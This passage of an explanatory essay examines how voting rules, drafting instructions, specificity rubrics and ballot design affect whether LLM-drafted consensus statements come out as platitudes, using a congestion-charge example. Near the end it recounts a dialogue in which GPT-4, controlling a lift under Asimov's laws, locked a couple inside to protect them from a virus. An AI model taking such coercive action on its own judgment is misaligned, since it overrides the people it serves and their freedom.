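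The veto rule's good scores are partly built in, since the researchers scored winners by how close they came to the core. Still, the experiment shows that a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements can be enough in practice, even though the proof uses much larger numbers.

Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a consensus statement directly. With a mixed electorate, it did nearly as well as the veto rule. They then repeated the test with all-progressive and all-conservative groups. The table gives average scores on abortion, where lower is better.

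| Method | Mixed voters | Progressive voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |
| Model sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Model also sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
| Model sees the statements and voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees the topic and descriptions of voters | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |

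A score of 0.2775 is very poor. It could mean, for example, that 60% of the voters all preferred 68% of the other statements. Chooi and colleagues had expected models to struggle with such groups, because developers train them to suit the general population. The model did worst when it knew nothing about the voters, but even with descriptions of them, its score was about 80 times the veto rule's. A middle position for the whole country apparently represents a conservative group poorly, and asking a model for "common ground" does not replace consulting the people concerned.

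These results are little help in judging whether the winning statements were platitudes, because the voters were simulated and nobody measured how much the statements committed the group to. The prompt for the 100 statements also told the model to write a "bridging" statement and look for common ground, which may be why even randomly chosen statements often did well. Even on abortion, where random choice did worst, 58% of the randomly chosen statements scored below 0.01. If many of the drafts were already bland, a rule could avoid every coalition's veto by choosing any of the bland ones.

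### When platitudes dominate the drafts

A change in the mix of drafts the generator produces can reverse the veto core's result, even if the voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose paraphrases of the platitude, P, make up 70% of the drafts, while A, B and the compromise, C, make up 10% each. The four residents who favour B prefer it and every version of P to C. Those drafts are 80% of the output, and the four residents hold 40% of the vote. The sum, 120%, exceeds 100%, so they can block C. Other coalitions can block A and B, which leaves only P.

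For these voters, a few thresholds determine which of the two statements survives.

- The four opponents can block C if B and P together exceed 60% of the drafts.
- The four supporters can block P if A and C together exceed 60%.
- The six residents who prefer C to P can block P if C alone exceeds 40%.

If a generator writes the trial 45% of the time, A and B 20% each, and the platitude 15%, the core would therefore contain only the trial. The core can exclude a platitude only if the generator writes enough statements that people prefer to it. An organiser who wants a bland result can get one by adding paraphrases of the platitude, though this would not work under a clone-independent rule.

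Because so much depends on the distribution of drafts, Chooi and colleagues want organisers to choose it carefully. They suggest three sources. One is a base model, meaning a language model before the extra training that turns it into an assistant, because base models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is a model trained specifically for the task. The third, which they used in their experiments, is a model told to write from the point of view of a randomly chosen voter.

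A politically moderate model would not solve the problem of platitudes, since it could write P most of the time. Writing from individual viewpoints is more promising. If the model wrote each resident's favourite statement, A and B would each make up 40% of the drafts and C 20%, and no coalition could block C. But P would also survive if anyone put it on the ballot, because the four supporters prefer exactly 60% of the drafts to it and need slightly more than that to block it. A would survive by the same narrow margin, so these drafts would also let a divisive statement back in.

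Chooi and colleagues also discuss weighting statements by how much voters value them. If each resident divides one unit of weight among the four statements in proportion to her ratings, C gets 30%, P gets 28%, and A and B get 21% each. The core is again C and P. This weighting limits the effect of repetition if paraphrases share one weight, but it requires ratings before the vote and can't distinguish a compromise from a platitude that people rate almost as highly.

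Minorities could also have too much power or too little. *Regularizing the Veto Core* introduces a family of rules with a setting, *k*, that sets the balance between minority protection and majority power. When *k* equals the number of candidates, the rule is the proportional veto core, and lower values favour majorities. A lower *k* would make it harder for four opponents to block the trial, but it might also let a majority impose the £10 charge.

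### Giving and withholding consent

The veto core uses only rankings, which don't show whether people find a statement acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the veto core selects the one option that nobody accepts.

Their case can be adapted to ten residents and eleven statements. Ten are definite proposals, and each resident strongly objects to a different one. The eleventh is "the congestion charge is an issue on which residents feel strongly". Every resident finds it unacceptable because it gives the council nothing to do, but ranks it just above the proposal she objects to. Each resident can then block that proposal by herself, even though the other nine accept it. No coalition can block the empty statement, so it is the only one left in the core.

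Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study collective consent, the question of which options a society should regard as acceptable. People rank the options and say which ones they accept. Several options may pass, or none, and a later process chooses among those that do. The researchers propose that an option can be excluded because too few people accept it, because it imposes too much on a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

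Their approval-weighted veto core combines the first two reasons. Only people who find an option unacceptable can help block it, and their power is their number divided by the number who accept it, instead of by the total number of voters. One objector against nine people who accept an option has a power of 1/9, or 11%, close to her 10% share of the group. Four objectors against six have 4/6, or 67%. As before, objectors can block the option if their power and the share of options they all prefer to it add up to more than 100%. An option that nobody accepts fails automatically, so no statement passes in the eleven-statement case.

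One test of the rules used 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. One version of the veto core only stopped people from blocking responses they accepted, and in 52 cases it passed a response that lacked majority acceptance. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold passed a response that a coalition could have blocked. The approval-weighted rule never passed either kind of response.

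For the ten residents and the original four statements, the result depends on what they are willing to accept.

| Residents accept statements they rate | Original veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or higher | C, P | C, P |
| 5 or higher | C, P | P |
| 6 or higher | C, P | None |

With the cutoff at 5, the four opponents do not accept the trial. They have 67% power against it and prefer half the statements to it, so they can block it. Nobody can block the platitude because everyone accepts it. The third reason for exclusion would also rule out the trial, since Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues hold that when everyone accepts one option, any option that somebody rejects should fail. A rule designed to protect minorities then leaves the residents with only the platitude.

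With the cutoff at 6, nobody accepts the platitude, so it fails. The opponents can still block the trial, so no statement passes. The council would learn that none of the drafts has the residents' consent, which is more informative than hearing that they all want transport to be fair.

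## Which design changes make a vague statement less likely to win?

Every voting rule discussed so far can elect a platitude. Organisers who want a definite statement can also change how the model drafts statements, which drafts reach the ballot, what else is on the ballot, and what happens to the winning text. Researchers have tested some drafting instructions and some methods of screening and revision, mostly using language models in place of human readers. The changes to the ballot and to the use of the result are mainly proposals, supported by reasoning and small examples.

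### Instructions to the drafter

The simplest change is to tell the model to be definite. When Boehmer and colleagues built PROSE, which writes slates within a word budget, they told GPT-4o to express "a single, clear stance" in great detail and to avoid listing several viewpoints.

The slate for Bowling Green includes both specific and vague statements. "BG needs traffic cameras to improve safety now" proposes something the city could adopt or reject, while few residents would dispute that "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions". The experiments did not isolate the effect of the instructions, so the slate might have been vaguer without them.

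PROSE also had a minimum length, ten words for the drug reviews and eight for Bowling Green, to keep meaningless fragments off the slate. Even so, one birth control slate ends with the single word "Disappointing", and 11 of the 19 Bowling Green statements have fewer than eight words. PROSE dropped the minimum at the lowest approval level, which may explain some of these short statements.

Length doesn't guarantee content either, because a drafter can meet any minimum length by padding. The statement about traffic cameras has eight words, while a 12-word statement on the same slate calls for urgent "traffic flow improvements" without naming any.

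Longer statements can be less definite. In one comparison, Boehmer and colleagues removed the word limit and asked for five statements on each topic. Six of the 15 statements about drugs call the drug a "mixed bag" and list its benefits and side effects. These six are the last two statements on each slate, where the algorithm probably had to represent the remaining participants. Without a word limit, the model could include both sides instead of choosing one, so a maximum length may prevent hedging better than a minimum.

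### Scoring content separately from support

Organisers can also score the content of each draft and reject drafts that say too little. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, developed such a score for a website that teaches people to find consensus. An AI interviewer first questioned 90 people in the US about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. Then 44 students drafted and revised a policy on each topic, while GPT-4.1 predicted how much each interviewee would support it. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only the distribution of support. The students whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus.

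The researchers rated the policies' specificity from 0 to 3.

| Score | What the statement contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aim that anyone could share | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" |
| 1 | A direction | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2 | At least one definite amount or condition | Raise the minimum wage to $15 |
| 3 | Several definite parts, often linked | Raise it to $18, with a tax on the top 1% paying for it and stipends for small businesses |

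Hearing the reasons made students more likely to acknowledge opposing views, but did not reliably make their statements more specific. Average specificity was 1.68 for students who could hear the reasons and 1.57 for those who could not, and both groups ended with predicted support of about 70% to 75%. One student who saw only the distribution described adding words to "mask the meaning of the statement itself".

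This is to be expected when the reward depends only on support. The researchers scored specificity afterwards, so the students had no reason to aim for it. Ravi and colleagues suggest that future versions could show people a quality score alongside predicted support, but they have not tested this.

A rubric used to screen statements needs a separate minimum score for specificity. Ravi and colleagues' overall score is the average of three parts, each scored from 0 to 1, for specificity, reasons and acknowledgement of other perspectives. The statement "transport should be fair because everyone needs to get to work, although drivers and bus passengers have different needs" would score 0 for specificity but could get full marks for the other two, for an average of 0.67. The one-year £5 trial with exemptions, stated without a reason, might score 0.67 for specificity, 0 for reasons and 1 for acknowledging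 opponents, for an average of 0.56. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore admit the vague statement and reject the specific one.

Drafters could also game a specificity score by adding irrelevant detail. "The council should hold at least two meetings about fair transport" contains a number but settles nothing about the charge. Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring, and its specificity scores agreed closely with those of two human coders, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But that test used only 12 statements, which the coders had already used to refine the rubric.

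The choice of question may affect how specific a statement is more than the drafter's access to reasons does. On the minimum wage, the two groups averaged 68% and 62% of the maximum specificity score, compared with 44% and 42% on hiring. Asking about an amount may lead to definite answers, so "what should it cost to drive into the centre?" might produce more specific drafts than "how should transport improve?" The evidence is weak because every student did the minimum wage first and some said they knew more about it.

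PROSE lowers a statement's predicted score for a person when the statement includes few details from that person's own text. Boehmer and colleagues added this penalty because they noticed that language models tended to rate short, generic statements more favourably. GPT-4o predicts two scores from 1 to 6, one for how far the person agrees with the statement and one for specificity, which is how many of the person's details the statement includes. PROSE then subtracts (6 − specificity)/5 from the agreement score.

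The penalty is never more than one point. Suppose a resident's predicted agreement is 6 for the platitude P ("transport should be fair to everyone") and 5 for the trial C, with specificity scores of 1 and 4. After the penalty, P scores 5 and C scores 4.6, so the platitude still wins. Users can multiply the penalty by a number they choose, and C would win with any number above about 1.67. The penalty also depends on how much people write. For a resident who wrote only that transport should be fair, P would include every detail she gave.

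### Testing drafts on cases

A detailed text can still leave readers unsure how to apply it. Researchers have recently studied this problem in rules for AI systems. Some developers train models to follow written principles and use a language model to judge which answers comply. If judge models apply a principle differently, the training becomes inconsistent.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025; a version appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Five language models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five failed to reach a unanimous judgment on more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring answers to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was more than 85%.

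Unanimity is a strict test. If each judge independently departed from a common answer only 13% of the time, the five would still disagree in about half of all cases. But Dong and colleagues report that Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open problems in constitutional preference reconstruction*, also found substantial disagreement, with different models applying the same constitution agreeing only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues concluded that a set of principles can be evaluated only together with whoever interprets it.

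He et al. tried two remedies. The first leaves the rule unchanged and tells the judges how to read it, using 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the words or following their broad purpose. They tested these on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For every rule, giving the judges no strategy produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others. For the congestion charge, a comparable instruction might be to read an exemption as covering only the people it names.

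The second remedy rewrites the rule. One model applies the rule using each of the 12 strategies in turn, and another revises the wording to reduce disagreement between the results. He et al. report that both remedies made judgements significantly more consistent. They did not test whether people would still endorse the rewritten rules, and a group statement needs their endorsement.

Their formal goal is to find the rule with the least disagreement in its worst case, with a penalty for undesirable features such as excessive length. DELTA, the ambiguity score that Dong and colleagues developed, instead averages disagreement over all cases. If readers agree completely on nine easy cases and split evenly on a tenth, the average disagreement is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the worst case is 1. A screen that uses the average therefore lets organisers hide a serious ambiguity by adding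 easy cases.

Like DELTA, a worst-case measure can still give a perfect score to a statement that permits everything. Suppose readers judge whether each of three statements permits or forbids each of four possible council decisions. "Split" means that half the readers chose each answer.

| Decision | C: a one-year £5 trial with exemptions | P: "transport should be fair to everyone" | "The council may adopt any policy" |
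|---|---|---|---|
| Charge £10 | Forbids | Split | Permits |
| Charge nothing | Forbids | Split | Permits |
| Charge £5 permanently | Forbids | Split | Permits |
| Charge £5 for a year, including night-shift nurses | Split | Split | Permits |
| Average disagreement | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Decisions that readers agree it forbids | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The third statement is the best of the three if judged on disagreement alone, although it settles nothing. A screen therefore also needs to count the disputed decisions that readers agree a statement rules out. Statement C rules out three, and the other two rule out none.

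Such a screen would be more useful if it predicted real disputes. The best evidence comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes argue afterwards about what the contract meant. Dong and colleagues report that Hall and Paschal's *Can AI fix bad rules?* (2026) used a language model and a rubric to score contracts for clarity. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that did not, the scores would pick out the disputed one about 75% of the time. But the rubric was designed specifically for these contracts, and whether a bet has paid off is usually a narrower question than what a group wants its council to do.

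Whoever chooses the cases can influence which drafts pass. Letting each camp submit cases would make it harder to leave out the difficult ones. Simulated readers are faster than human readers, but Dong and colleagues warn that relying on them uncritically could give policymaking "a veneer of stakeholder consultation". In the experiment on campus speech policies, human participants took a median of 18 minutes to apply two policies to 20 cases each. At that rate, applying four finalists to five cases each would take about nine minutes, which a group could fit into a discussion session.

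### Removing near-duplicates

Paraphrases easily accumulate in PROSE's slates, even though the system gives people proportional representation. One slate includes both a statement that a pill "works well after initial side effects settle down" and another that replaces "settle down" with "subside". Boehmer and colleagues explain that a long statement often has strong support but narrowly misses the number of supporters it needs. The algorithm then accepts a shorter statement that satisfies some of the same people and removes those people from consideration. When it lowers the required level of approval, the long statement no longer has enough potential supporters left, so the algorithm accepts another short one instead.

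Organisers could group similar drafts and put only one from each group on the ballot. This would help most under the Borda count, where paraphrases can make a platitude win, and under the veto core, where repeated platitudes can block a compromise. It would matter less under the Schulze method, which is already unaffected by perfect clones. Comparing wording can wrongly match a statement with its opposite, so it might be safer to treat two drafts as duplicates only if readers apply them the same way to every case.

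Even then, somebody has to choose which version to keep, and a preference for the shorter one could remove a useful detail that the cases didn't test. Removing duplicates from a slate also removes information, because three similar statements out of five show that about 60% of people share that view. Organisers could remove the duplicates and print the number of people each remaining statement represents, but the proportionality guarantees would no longer apply to the shortened slate.

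### Changing the ballot

Counting only "strongly agree" ratings could make a vague statement less likely to win, because more ambiguous Habermas Machine statements have been found to receive fewer of them. But like a higher bar for approval, it can also eliminate compromises. In the congestion charge example, it would give the same result as plurality voting, a tie between A (the £10 charge) and B (no charge).

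A possible solution is to reward strong support while limiting opposition. For example, the winner could be the statement with the most 7s among those that nobody rates below 4. Only C and P would qualify, and C would win with two 7s to P's none. But this rule is easy to manipulate. Three opponents of the charge could each give P a 7 to make it win, or one could rate C a 3 to exclude it. Allowing one or two low ratings would prevent a single opponent from excluding C, but it wouldn't stop three from making P win.

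A "none of these" option lets people reject a weak list, but it blocks P only if they would rather have no statement than a platitude. The organisers therefore need to explain what happens if it wins. If the model then writes new drafts, people lose little but time by choosing it. If the process ends, opponents of the charge have a reason to choose it even over drafts they could accept, because the city currently has no charge.

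Putting a concrete reference proposal on every ballot would stop a platitude from winning just because the generator wrote nothing definite that most people could support. If the generator left out C and the organisers supplied it, C would beat P by 6 to 4. But if they supplied A instead, P would win by the same margin, so the organisers could influence the result by choosing the reference. They could reduce that influence by asking everyone privately for their preferred charge and using the median as the reference.

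Experiments with vague politicians give limited support to the idea that adding a central reference proposal makes a vague statement less likely to win. American voters who saw no party labels tended to prefer a politician with a precise position to one whose vague position covered a range centered on it, but German voters split almost evenly. Voters offered a definite central proposal might therefore still not prefer it.

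Participants could also vote on what should happen in particular cases. If most say that night-shift nurses should not pay, the organisers can check whether the winning statement exempts them. A vague text could still win, but the council would have the votes on these cases to guide it. However, majorities on separate questions may not add up to a sensible policy. Residents might support a £5 charge and then vote to exempt carers, night workers, tradespeople and parents one at a time, until hardly anyone has to pay.

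### Asking what a statement rules out

In the Habermas Machine's critique round, participants can say whatever they like about the winning draft. Designers could instead ask them to name something that a member of the group wants and the statement rules out. If nobody can, the draft probably settles nothing, and the system should generate another.

People's answers would be more useful if the organisers distinguished uncertainty from disagreement. Dong and colleagues describe Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a procedure that measures the two separately. It gives people more context when they are unsure, and has them deliberate when they are sure but disagree. Chen and Zhang found that this reduced both uncertainty and disagreement, whereas applying one remedy to every case tended to reduce one and worsen the other. If each resident is unsure whether £5 counts as "modest", a revision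 can add the figure. If half are certain that "residents" includes people in the suburbs and half are certain that it doesn't, they need to discuss who should be exempt.

The pointed question could make the statement vaguer, because it gives the generator a list of everything people object to, and the easiest way to satisfy those people is to delete the parts they dislike. One safeguard would be to reject any revision that settles fewer of the disputed cases than the draft it replaces, but this would also prevent a group from withdrawing a commitment that it had good reason to reconsider.

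The residents' answers can remain useful after the vote. He and colleagues point out that courts can use records of legislative debates to resolve ambiguities in laws, while the people who write principles for AI systems leave no comparable record. Attaching the answers to the final statement would give the council a similar record, though He and colleagues also note that lawyers often disagree about how to use such records.

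### Making voters bear the cost

Voters risk nothing by supporting a platitude if nobody will act on it. They might be more careful if they knew that somebody would have to apply the text and could do so in a way they disliked.

Suppose the organisers announce that a resident drawn at random will decide whatever the winning statement leaves open. P leaves everything open, so it becomes a lottery with a 40% chance of A, 40% of B and 20% of C. If the original ratings measure how good each outcome is for each resident, P's value falls from 5 to the averages below.

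| Residents | Value of P as a lottery | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Four who want the charge | 4.4 | 6 |
| Four who oppose it | 4.0 | 4 |
| Two who prefer a trial | 3.4 | 7 |

Six residents now prefer C and the four opponents are indifferent, although four residents originally preferred P. (The example ignores the exemptions that C leaves open.)

The effect depends on who will apply the text. If supporters of the charge control the council and expect the council to read "fair" as £10, the platitude (P) is worth 7 to them and C only 6, so they have a reason to vote for P. Opponents who share that expectation should then vote against it. A random draw avoids giving one side this advantage, but few councils would agree to be bound by it.

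Giving a vote practical consequences may not be enough to keep vague statements from winning. A paper by He and colleagues discusses a project in which about 1,000 US adults cast more than 38,000 votes on principles for an AI system. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project then reworded the most widely supported statements so that developers could use them in training. The paper considers some of the project's principles, such as choosing the "most worthwhile" response, too vague to give clear guidance. The rewording may have caused some of the vagueness, which would hardly have affected the participants themselves.

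### When specificity goes too far

All these measures can reward a statement for being more precise than the group's actual agreement. Residents who want charges of £4, £5 and £6 might all accept a statement that says £5, even though nobody considered why it should be exactly £5. "Between £4 and £6" would describe their agreement more accurately. A rubric can make this problem worse, since it gives the top score to a policy that includes a new tax whether or not anyone has examined the tax.

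Precise wording also gives up flexibility in unforeseen circumstances. He and colleagues argue that the value of broad wording depends on having institutions that can correct misreadings. They illustrate the risk of lacking such institutions with a dialogue in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. A council that reviews the charge every year and hears appeals can safely use broader wording than a system that applies the text without supervision.

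Requiring detail can also exclude people who agree on only part of a policy. In a simulation with five issues, Boehmer and colleagues found that requiring every statement to address all five left some group with a valid complaint in 31 of 100 populations, even when the simulated models made no errors. When statements could leave issues out, this happened in none.

Residents who agree only in part need a statement that is definite about what they share and leaves the rest open. For example, "The city should reduce traffic in the centre, and the council should decide between a charge and road closures after a public hearing" would fail a test that required a price. But it rules out doing nothing, and it names who must make the remaining decision. A fair test would cover only the questions the statement claims to settle, and would check that the residents were disputing at least one of them.
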